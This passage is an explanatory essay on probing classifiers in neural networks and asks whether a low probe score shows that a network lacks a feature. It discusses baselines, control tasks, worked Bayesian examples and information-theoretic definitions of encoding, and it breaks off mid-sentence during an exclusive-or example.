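# Does Low Probing Accuracy Show That a Feature Is Absent From a Model?

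## What a probe measures and what its score is compared with

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information that activity carries. It usually predicts a simple property of the input, called a feature, such as the tense of a sentence, the part of speech of a word or the colour of an object in a picture. Researchers use probes because training sets a network's millions or billions of weights automatically, without explaining them, so nobody can read the network directly. They take accurate predictions as evidence that the network's activity carries the feature, and have often concluded from poor predictions that the feature is missing. Whether the conclusion that a feature is missing is sound depends on how the experiment works and what the probe's score is compared with.

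### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The activations for an input at a given layer and position form a vector, which is a representation of that input.

Position matters because a network for text commonly produces one vector per word. To get a single vector for a whole sentence, the network's designers may keep only the last vector, average them all, or take the largest value in each coordinate. A network therefore has many representations of the same sentence, and a probe usually reads just one.

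### One experiment, step by step

For example, the feature could be tense and the task could be natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If the children were swimming in the lake, it follows that they were in the water, but not that they enjoyed it.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, ran this experiment as one of many. They first trained an encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, on the main task, which used about a million sentence pairs with inference labels. They then froze the encoder so that its weights could no longer change. Alain and Bengio (2016), who brought probes to image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likewise stressed that a probe must never influence the network. They suggested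 thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points.

Conneau and colleagues then took a new set of sentences from books, each 5 to 28 words long, and used 100,000 to train the probe, 10,000 to tune it and 10,000 to test it. An automatic parser labelled each sentence as past or present according to its main verb, and the two labels were equally common. They ran the sentences through the frozen encoder and trained the probe, a classifier, to predict the label from the resulting vector alone. The probing accuracy is the share of test sentences whose tense the probe predicts correctly. No main-verb form in the test sentences appeared as a main verb in the training sentences, so the probe could not succeed simply by memorising that "barked" is past.

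Probing involves two easily confused tasks, each with its own dataset. In the notation of Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, the original model *f* learns the main task from a dataset *D*<sub>O</sub>, here the inference pairs. The probe *g* learns the probing task from a dataset *D*<sub>P</sub>, here the labelled sentences from books. The score depends on all four. A low score can therefore come from the network, but also from a badly chosen probe, from too few or badly labelled probing examples, or from probing sentences unlike anything in the main task's data.

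### Linear and nonlinear probes

The simplest common probe is linear. It multiplies the representation *h* by a matrix of learned weights *W*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result into probabilities, softmax(*Wh* + *b*). For a feature with two values, such as past and present tense, the probe predicts "past" when a weighted sum of the entries of *h* is above a threshold and "present" when it is below.

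A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), puts one or more hidden layers between the representation and the answer, so it can detect combinations that no weighted sum can. Suppose a network encodes tense in two coordinates, each either +1 or −1. The signs match for past tense and differ for present tense, and all four combinations are equally common. An MLP could read the tense perfectly, while a linear probe would get at most three of the four combinations right.

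*Pareto Probing* (2020) explains why a stronger probe is not always better. Researchers have to train a probe for accuracy, or they cannot tell whether the feature is there to extract, but a very complex probe may have learned the probing task on its own. The paper therefore treats accuracy and simplicity as two goals and looks at the trade-off between them.

Linear probes have another advantage, which matters most when scores are low. As Alain and Bengio point out, fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. There is no such guarantee for an MLP, so its low score may only reflect a failure of training. Even a linear probe can stop training too early, however. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, report that some of their linear classifiers hit an iteration limit before fully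 converging, though the scores were high anyway.

### Is 87.8 a high number?

Belinkov asks how to interpret an imaginary probing result, which can't be done from the accuracy alone. The most basic comparison is with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If the probe predicts tense and there are two equally common tenses, this baseline is 50%. A higher score shows that the probe has found information that helps predict the label, but not that the network learned it.

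Researchers compare a probe's score with an untrained baseline. They take the same architecture with its random initial weights, collect representations from it, and train the same kind of probe on them. A random network generally does not destroy the information that enters it. Alain and Bengio found that on a standard handwritten-digit recognition task, the layers of an untrained network cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

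Conneau and colleagues' results for tense show how much the choice of comparison matters. The encoder here reads the sentence in both directions and keeps its last state.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy on tense (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (majority class) | 50.0 |
| Sentence length only | 56.5 |
| Word frequencies | 77.7 |
| Encoder trained on inference | 79.7 |
| The same encoder, untrained | 84.9 |
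| Average of the word vectors | 89.1 |

An accuracy of 79.7% is far above the majority-class baseline but five points below the untrained encoder, and a plain average of word vectors scores higher still. The untrained encoder does well because its input, like the trained encoder's, was word vectors already trained on large amounts of text, and those vectors carry tense. Most sentences also repeat the main verb's tense elsewhere, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was the majority tense of the whole sentence.

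Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, measured how much pretrained word vectors contribute to probing accuracy. Probes for tense were about 75 to 84% accurate on inference networks that started from these vectors, and about 60 to 63% accurate on networks that started from random ones.

Nor does training on inference always lower the score. With a convolutional encoder, Conneau and colleagues got 81.3% after training and 78.2% before it.

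The gap between trained and untrained networks varies just as much in recent work. A S and colleagues probed a network that designs drug molecules and found that probes recovered every tested property almost as well from an untrained copy, with the score for drug-likeness within 0.005 of the trained network's. They concluded that the high scores reflect the architecture and the way it takes in atoms, not anything the network learned. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports the opposite for small transformers trained to follow a chain of links from node to node, where probes on an untrained copy stayed within 0.008 of chance. The results presumably differ because molecular properties can be read fairly directly from the input, whereas the third node in a chain has to be computed.

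These baselines provide a lower reference point for a probe's score. For an upper one, researchers can train a dedicated model to predict the feature from the raw input, without using the frozen network. If a model trained only to recognise tense reaches 63%, a probe is unlikely to do much better, and the low accuracy is probably due to the labels or the sentences.

Conneau and colleagues estimated the ceiling in another way. One of them checked 200 test sentences by hand and found the parser's tense labels correct in 85% of them. The average of word vectors scored 89.1%, which is above that ceiling. A score can exceed a ceiling of this kind because the ceiling is an estimate, with a margin of about five points either way for a sample of 200, and because a classifier can also learn a parser's systematic mistakes.

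The cases below use invented numbers to show how these comparisons change how to interpret a single result. In each, a probe for past and present tense scores 60%.

| Case | Majority class | Untrained baseline | Dedicated model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 52 | 63 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 78 | 96 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 74 | 95 | 60 |

In case A, 60% is a high score. The dedicated model scores only 11 points above the untrained baseline, and the probe scores 8 points above that baseline. In case B, 60% is low, because tense is easy to recover from the sentences and even random weights preserve much of it. Tense is harder for this probe to read from the trained network than from the random one, but we can't tell from the score whether the information is gone or has only changed form. In case C, the probe may have learned nothing and be answering "past" every time.

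The size of the test set matters too. Random guessing scores 60% or higher about one time in ten on 50 balanced examples, but almost never on 10,000.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained baseline varies the network and keeps the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on the probe itself. Their example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word. For the control task they drew a tag at random for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed wherever that word occurred, so that "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. No network has learned these arbitrary pairings. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

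selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP could have reached much of its score by memorising words. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on real tags barely changed (97.2%) and its selectivity rose to 16.6. They likened probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because the result depends on the probe's ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given.

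Selectivity can also provide evidence that a trained layer holds information beyond what random weights preserve, even when a probe scores about the same on an untrained network. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version of the network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied on something other than word identity to reach similar accuracy.

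The opposite mistake is to treat low selectivity as evidence that a feature is absent, when it only makes a high score hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang also probed for grammatical structure, by predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on. On the first layer an MLP scored 92.5%, six points above the untrained version, yet its selectivity was −1.0. If selectivity measured how much syntax the layer holds, this result would mean it holds none. But the negative value means that the random task was slightly easier for this probe than the real one, which is not very surprising, since the probe only had to memorise one of three rules for each word.

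Control tasks are still used. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity instead of raw accuracy to track what language models learn during training, and extends the random labels from single words to pairs and triples of words. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit features of words better than features of sentences. Sentences seldom recur, so a tense probe has no fixed list of items to memorise. For sentence-level features, Ravichander and colleagues designed control datasets, which change the main task's data instead of the probing task's labels.

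### Controls for a probe that fails

Nearly all of these checks are meant to stop researchers from trusting a high score too easily. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that, without a statistical correction, found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. Similarly, a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights, with better than trivial accuracy. The paper proposes testing every finding against a randomised network. This guards well against false positives but does little to reveal when a probe has missed a feature.

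Using a simple probe is a common precaution, but it makes misses more likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, recommends the least expressive probe that will do, along with control-task baselines. Such a probe can compute little on its own, which makes its success more convincing but its failure less so. The survey therefore says it is inappropriate to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. *Excess Separability* (2026) also describes the consensus as being that a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point.

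When a probe fails, the most useful of the comparisons above is the dedicated model. If that model scores 96%, the labels are sound and tense can be identified from the sentences. But the dedicated model reads the raw text and can adjust all its weights, so its success does not show that a small probe, trained on a limited number of examples, would have found tense in a frozen vector if it were there. Showing that requires a positive control, in which the same kind of probe is trained on the same number of examples and applied to a representation already known to contain tense. If the probe scores 60% there too, the 60% from the inference network is no evidence that tense is missing.

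## The argument from a failed probe to a missing feature

The argument that a low score reveals a missing feature has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the network had the feature, this probe would predict it accurately.
2. This probe does not predict it accurately.
3. Therefore, the network does not have the feature.

The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion is too. Researchers can check the second premise by comparing the score with suitable baselines. The first is harder to check because it concerns how the probe would have performed if the network had the feature, which the failed experiment does not test. The conclusion is also broader than the measurement, since it covers the whole network and the probe read only one representation. Readers may be tempted to extend it further, to what such networks can learn.

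### Who has drawn the inference

Belinkov observes that researchers take low probing accuracy to mean that the representation either lacks the property or holds it in an unusable form, and quotes two early papers as examples.

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal "hidden state", to solve sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). They reasoned that if a network computes a quantity or keeps track of it, a classifier should be able to extract that quantity from the hidden state. They wrote that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state".

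Hupkes and colleagues used this reasoning to choose between two ways of solving the sums. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the intermediate results, while a cumulative strategy keeps a running total. After the 3 in the sum above, the recursive strategy gives −1 (2 − 3) and the cumulative strategy gives 6 (5 − 2 + 3). They trained linear probes to predict both quantities at every step. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the correlation between prediction and target was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive values. They concluded that the network was unlikely to be following a fully recursive strategy.

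This argument is stronger than one based on a single low score, because the same kind of probe recovered the running total from the same internal states and so was not generally too weak. It could still have missed the recursive values if the network stored them in a nonlinear form.

The other paper, *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016), makes the inference its "basic premise" but immediately qualifies it. Adi and colleagues wrote that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from a representation, the property is not encoded in it, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". The qualification matters because a representation can contain information that nothing downstream could easily extract.

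"Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks" shows how easily researchers can be wrong about what a representation holds. One of the representations it tested was a plain average of word vectors, which the researchers did not expect to encode sentence length. Yet classifiers sorted sentences into eight length bands with 45 to 65% accuracy, against about 20% for always guessing the most common band. The main reason seems to be that averaging more vectors tends to give a vector of smaller magnitude, so the magnitude indicates the number of words. A linear probe could have missed much of this, because it computes only weighted sums of a vector's entries, and magnitude is not a weighted sum.

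Researchers still infer that a feature is absent when a probe fails to find it. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed a small language model by restricting most of its weights to three values, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The compressed model answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions, so they could not tell from its answers whether it had lost the knowledge or only the ability to pick a letter. They therefore trained a linear probe to predict the correct answer from the final layer. The probe scored 43.76% on the original model and 26.19% on the compressed one (chance is 25%). They concluded that the knowledge was "substantially absent" from the compressed model's representation.

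For that representation, the conclusion is quite well supported. The original model's answers were 44.72% correct, so the probe recovered nearly everything the model could express. A language model also scores next words by taking weighted sums of the final layer's activations, so if a linear probe cannot extract the answer there, the model's output stage probably can't either. But the result does not show that the knowledge is gone from earlier layers.

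Others do not draw the inference even after careful tests. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked in a language model's activations for information about the path the model had not chosen in a simple symbolic environment. In one experiment, after specified positive controls had succeeded, the probe's accuracy was 52.1%, which was not significantly different from the chance level of 50% (*p* = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that the information is absent, reasoning that a failed detection limits only what the particular instrument and population can show.

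An earlier probe in the same work had 2.0% accuracy on pairs of environments, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. This gap is a reason for caution, because either the activations had lost information that could be worked out from the input, or the probe was bad at extracting it.

### Rival explanations of a low score

Suppose that a probe's score really is low, by every baseline. There are at least four possible explanations.

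The network may be unable to learn the feature. For example, a network that only averages its word vectors produces the same vector for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", and training can't change that.

The model may never have needed the feature for its main task. If researchers train a network to recognise digits printed in coloured ink, and the colour is unrelated to the digit, the network can discard the colour without making more mistakes.

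The representation may carry the feature in a form that the probe cannot read. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), linear probes did poorly at predicting whether each square was black, white or empty, and two-layer nonlinear probes did much better. The nonlinear probe's greater power does not fully explain this improvement, since on an untrained network it was still wrong about 26% of the time, barely better than a linear probe on the same network.

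*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that linear probes work on Othello-GPT if they predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". The two players alternate, so a black piece is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine whose piece it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network did not track the board.

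Finally, the test may have been too weak, for instance because the probe had too few training examples.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train classifiers on brain scans. *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use* gives three possible reasons for chance-level accuracy in a brain region: the conditions being compared do not recruit the region, its activity differs between them in a way that the classifier cannot detect, or it responds to both in the same way. The researchers had selected regions that were active during the movement task, which made the first reason unlikely, but they acknowledged that the second was difficult to rule out. *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* adds that decoding may fail simply because of how the information is laid out across the cortex.

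The selection of active regions is a useful precedent because it shows that researchers can rule out some explanations with evidence from outside the classifier, without building a better classifier.

### Three claims of absence

The meaning of "absent" determines which of these explanations threaten the conclusion. It can mean that the feature is missing from this representation, that it is missing from this trained network, or that this kind of network cannot learn it. The table shows whether each claim would be true under each explanation, with an extra row for a feature that is elsewhere in the network.

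| Reason for the low score | Missing from this representation | Missing from this trained network | Beyond what this kind of network can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network cannot learn the feature | True | True | True |
| The main task did not need the feature, and training left it out | True | True | Unsettled |
| The feature is in another layer or position | True | False | False |
| The feature is here, but the probe cannot read its form | False | False | False |
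| The test was too weak | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

In the second row, relevance to the main task causes confusion. Suppose a probe for ink colour fails on the digit network, and someone objects that the network never needed colour. If the claim was only that this representation lacks colour, the objection explains why the claim is true. But if the claim was that this architecture cannot learn colour, the objection is serious, because the same architecture might learn colour easily if the task were to name the ink. Testing that claim would require training the architecture on a task that needs colour.

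Ravichander and colleagues found that networks often encode features that their main task does not need. So a feature's irrelevance to the task can explain why it is missing, but researchers still have to establish that it is missing.

A network receives the whole sentence as input, and the tense can be worked out from the sentence, so the earliest activations must carry the tense in some form. Sion points out that the activations of a deterministic network cannot hold any information beyond its input, and that what matters is how the network represents and organises that information. A sensible claim that tense is missing from the whole trained network therefore has to mean that no layer holds it in a form that a stated class of probes could extract. Supporting even this claim takes probes at many layers and positions, whereas most failed probes read only one.

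### When a failed search is evidence

The inference still has some value. People often reason correctly from failed searches. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* gives the example of a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing, suspects that there are no durians, sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working, and concludes that the shop has none.

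An argument from ignorance accepts a claim only because nobody has disproved it. The shopper has actual evidence that there is no durian, because durians are easy to smell and smelling the mandarin showed that the shopper's nose works. In Hupkes and colleagues' experiment, the running total provided the same kind of check on the probe. Neither check is perfect, since a nose that detects mandarins could still miss durians.

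Matthew Brewer, writing about the geosciences, defends treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence on the practical ground that it gives researchers a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. The first premise of the probing argument relies on several such hypotheses: that the labels are right, that the probe's training succeeded, that the researchers chose the right layer, and that the feature is in a form the probe can read. A researcher who provisionally concludes that the feature is missing has a reason to test each of them. This justifies using the inference as a step in an investigation, but it does not justify believing the conclusion.

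In discussing whether a network relies on a feature for its main task, Ravichander and colleagues write of probing that "a negative result here can be more meaningful than a positive one". A high score cannot establish reliance, because the encoding may be incidental. But a network cannot rely on information it does not carry, so a low score can count against reliance. The remark does not support the whole argument, since it has no bearing on whether the network could have learned the feature.

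Even the claim about reliance depends on the first premise. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an exception found by Nadaf, who studied vectors that steer a language model towards a task when added to its activations. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, these vectors steered the output even though a two-layer probe and two other decoding methods failed to read the answer.

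### Repeated failure and the limits of proof

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the child's failure does not show that an adult would fail. A single failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent. But if every attempted probe fails, Yetman argues, this is strong though defeasible evidence that the representation carries no information about the feature or anything that correlates with it.

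The strength of this argument depends on which probes the researchers try. Ten linear probes trained on the same labels at the same layer are likely to miss the same things. Yetman therefore recommends using many different probes, and supports a suggestion to take the smallest successful probe from each of several families.

Yetman also infers that where all probes fail, the network is probably using a strategy such as a look-up table, which stores answers instead of working them out. This inference makes sense only if the network does something that depends on the feature. If an inference network never needed tense, it has no tense-related behaviour for a look-up table to explain.

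Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a limit on what we can infer from a probe's output. Let φ(*s*) be the representation of an input *s*, and let *p* be the probe. If *p*(φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>)) and *p*(φ(*s*<sub>2</sub>)) differ, then the two representations must differ too, so the network distinguishes the inputs at that point. The reverse does not hold if the probe gives the same output for different representations. For example, a probe that adds two coordinates outputs 5 for both (2, 3) and (4, 1), so its output cannot show that they differ. A probe can therefore establish absence only if it preserves all the information in the representation it reads. Ordinary probes lose a great deal of it, as when a tense probe reduces hundreds of numbers to one of two labels.

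Researchers can sometimes prove that a feature is absent by comparing the representations directly. Averaging the word vectors gives the same result for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so no probe could tell those two sentences apart from their averages. But this doesn't show that averages carry no information about word order in general. When Adi and colleagues gave a classifier the average for a sentence along with the vectors of two of its words, it predicted which word came first with 70% accuracy, against 50% by chance. They suggest this is because some words tend to come before others in ordinary sentences.

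Mahran's result is compatible with Yetman's view because it concerns proof, while Yetman is discussing evidence. Very few empirical claims can be proved, so it is more useful to ask how much a low score should change someone's mind, which can be calculated.

### How much a low score should change one's mind

*Replication of null results* sets out the standard Bayesian rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

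The prior odds are the odds, before the experiment, that the feature is absent, and the posterior odds are the same odds after it. For a failed probe, the Bayes factor is the probability of a low score if the feature is absent, divided by the probability of a low score if it is present. A low score is evidence that the feature is absent if the Bayes factor is well above 1, but it provides little evidence either way if the factor is close to 1. The philosopher Elliott Sober also uses a likelihood ratio of this kind to measure the strength of evidence.

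Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the representation lacks tense. Suppose also that if tense is absent, the probe has a 95% chance of scoring low and a 5% chance of scoring high by luck or by memorising. How strongly a low score supports the absence of tense then depends on how often the probe would miss tense if it were there.

| Chance of missing a feature that is present | Bayes factor | Probability of absence after a low score |
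|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 4.75 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.95 |

If the probe would miss tense half the time, the researcher should now put the probability of absence at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 0.66. If it would miss tense only 5% of the time, the probability is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 0.95. The experiment and its result could look identical in both cases, so researchers need positive controls to estimate the miss rate, which expresses the first premise as a number.

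Some researchers prefer a blanket rule for negative results. Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that a negative result from intervening on a network's activations supports only the verdict "not established", because the effect might run through a different subspace, a nonlinear encoding or untested components. This rule sensibly guards against overclaiming, but if researchers applied it to probes, a Bayes factor of 1.9 and one of 19 would get the same verdict, even though the second is ten times as strong.

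The same arithmetic applies when several probes fail. Suppose that five probes all fail to find a feature, and that each would miss it half the time if it were present. If their errors are independent, their Bayes factors multiply to 1.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 25, and the probability of absence rises to 0.96. If the probes always succeed or fail together, the four extra failures add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.66.

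A low score is stronger evidence that an architecture cannot learn a feature when the task needs that feature. Take the good probe, which misses a present feature only 5% of the time, and suppose there is an even chance that the architecture cannot learn colour. Suppose too that if it can learn colour but the task does not need it, training leaves colour out of the representation 80% of the time. A low score then raises the probability that colour is missing from the representation from 0.90 to 0.99. It raises the probability that the architecture cannot learn colour only from 0.50 to 0.55, because a network that can learn colour would probably have produced a low score too. Now suppose that the task does need colour, so that a network that can learn it would leave it out only 10% of the time. The same low score then raises the probability that the architecture cannot learn colour from 0.50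 to 0.87.

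## What it means for a model to encode a feature

Researchers have to define "present" before they can estimate how often a probe misses a feature that is present. Under the broadest definition, which comes from information theory, a representation encodes a feature if knowing the representation would reduce uncertainty about the feature for someone who could draw every possible conclusion from it. Many modern language models encode every feature of the text they receive by this definition, so a useful claim of absence usually needs a narrower definition, based on what a reader with limited abilities can extract.

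### Mutual information and the strongest probe

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a feature *T* it is *H*(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*t*), which comes to 1 bit when past and present tense are equally common. The conditional entropy *H*(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the representation *R*. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

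*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

For tense, it is 0 if the representation gives no clue and 1 bit if the representation settles the matter.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate this quantity. Nobody can compute *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities. A probe provides a substitute, the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gives to the correct label. The cross-entropy equals *H*(*T* | *R*) plus a penalty for getting the probabilities wrong, and the penalty is never negative. Therefore

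*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − cross-entropy of the probe.

A better probe has a smaller penalty and gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, which contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. For English parts of speech, the entropy *H*(*T*) was 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on the rest of the sentence, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. So BERT's vectors held at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, about 94% of *H*(*T*).

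A probe, however strong, can only put a lower bound on the mutual information between a representation and a feature. If a probe extracts 3.38 bits, the representation contains at least that much information about the feature, sampling error aside. The representation might still determine the feature completely even if a probe extracts only 0.1 bits.

### Processing cannot add information

Computing something from *R* cannot increase the information about *T* (the data processing inequality), so *I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) for any function *c*. A network computes its representation from the sentence, so the representation cannot contain more information about tense than the sentence does.

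Pimentel and colleagues also used the inequality to compare BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. If BERT's vector identifies the word, it must hold at least as much information about the part of speech as the fastText vector, because knowing the word is enough to look up its fastText vector. But their estimate of this information was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, though only slightly in Telugu. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and the probe on fastText left 0.23. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, using about 38,000 training words for Turkish. They attribute the lower estimates to limited training data. Even a strong probe can therefore miss information that must be present in theory.

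The theory assumes that no two sentences get the same vectors. If that is true, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about every feature as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues thought the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and a continuous space has room for all of them.

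### Transformers that lose nothing

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right architecture behind most current language models. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. They showed that the map from a prompt to the representation at its last position is injective "almost surely", meaning with probability one over the random initial weights. The proof has five steps:

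1. The representation is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
2. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their representations is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
3. It is not zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that separate the prompts. For example, one attention head can copy the first token (a word or piece of a word) at which they differ.
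4. Random initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution land in a set with no volume with probability zero.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region that has volume into a set that has none. Training for any finite number of steps therefore keeps the probability at zero.

The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so the result covers all pairs of prompts at once. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions. The two closest prompts in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

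The proof treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. Rounding seems to matter little in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama 3 or Qwen models on large sets of prompts, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. The architecture is a more important limit. An encoder that averages word vectors can map different sentences to the same vector, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem, so an image network may discard the colour of a digit's ink.

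However, the broadest claim of absence is nearly always false for the language models that the theorem covers. If tense can be worked out from the prompt, the last representation holds all the information needed to work it out. Nikolaou and colleagues say that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

A representation can still strictly lack information that only later text supplies, and no probe is needed to show this. In a left-to-right model, the representation at each position depends only on the text up to that position. So in "The children by the lake swam", the vector at "lake" cannot hold the tense of "swam", beyond whatever the first five words suggest about it.

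The theorem also applies to the network before training, so mutual information cannot distinguish a network that has learned to track tense from one with random weights. Most researchers who probe for tense want to make that distinction.

Saying that information is present in a model's representations may mean only that it can be recovered by a search that uses a full copy of the network. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm takes the representations at every position and rebuilds the prompt one token at a time, running the network on candidate tokens until the result matches. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computation,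 since there is only one right answer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) goes further and counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Encrypted messages pose the same problem. An intercepted message contains the enemy's plans in the sense of mutual information, because unlimited computing power would reveal them, but it is useless to someone who cannot break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a definition that includes the reader. They choose a family *V* of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define

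*H*<sub>V</sub>(*T* | *R*) = inf<sub>*f* ∈ *V*</sub> E[−log<sub>2</sub> *f*[*R*](*T*)]

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*R* → *T*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*T* | ∅) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*T* | *R*).

Here *f*[*R*](*T*) is the probability that predictor *f* assigns to the correct label after seeing *R*. E is the average over examples, inf is the lowest average loss that members of the family can reach or approach, and ∅ means the predictor sees no input. V-information, also called usable information, is therefore the amount by which seeing *R* reduces this lowest loss. It cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require the family to include predictors that ignore their input. If the family contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

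V-information does not obey the data processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information, but it greatly increases the information a reader can use. A network's layers can similarly take information about tense that is scattered across a sentence and put it in a form that a linear probe can read. In this sense, a network can learn a feature that is already present in its input.

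The new definition also changes what a failed probe can show. Xu and colleagues prove that if the losses are bounded and the predictor family is not too complex, an estimate from a sample is probably close to the true V-information, with an error that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. The guarantee limits underestimates as well as overestimates, so a low estimate from enough examples is evidence that usable information is low. This assumes that training found the best predictor in the family, which is a safer assumption for linear probes than for multilayer ones.

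### The exclusive-or example

The difference between the two definitions is easiest to see with two fair coin flips, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. Let the feature be *a* XOR *b* (exclusive or), which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The earlier example of tense stored in two signs has the same structure.

If the representation is the pair (*a*, *b*), it determines the feature. The feature has 1 bit of entropy, and none of it remains once the pair is known, so the mutual information between the representation and the feature is 1 bit.

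Logistic regression, the usual linear probe for a feature with two values, computes a score *z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b* + *c* and converts it into a probability. A positive score favours the answer 1. Whatever the weights, the scores for the four pairs satisfy

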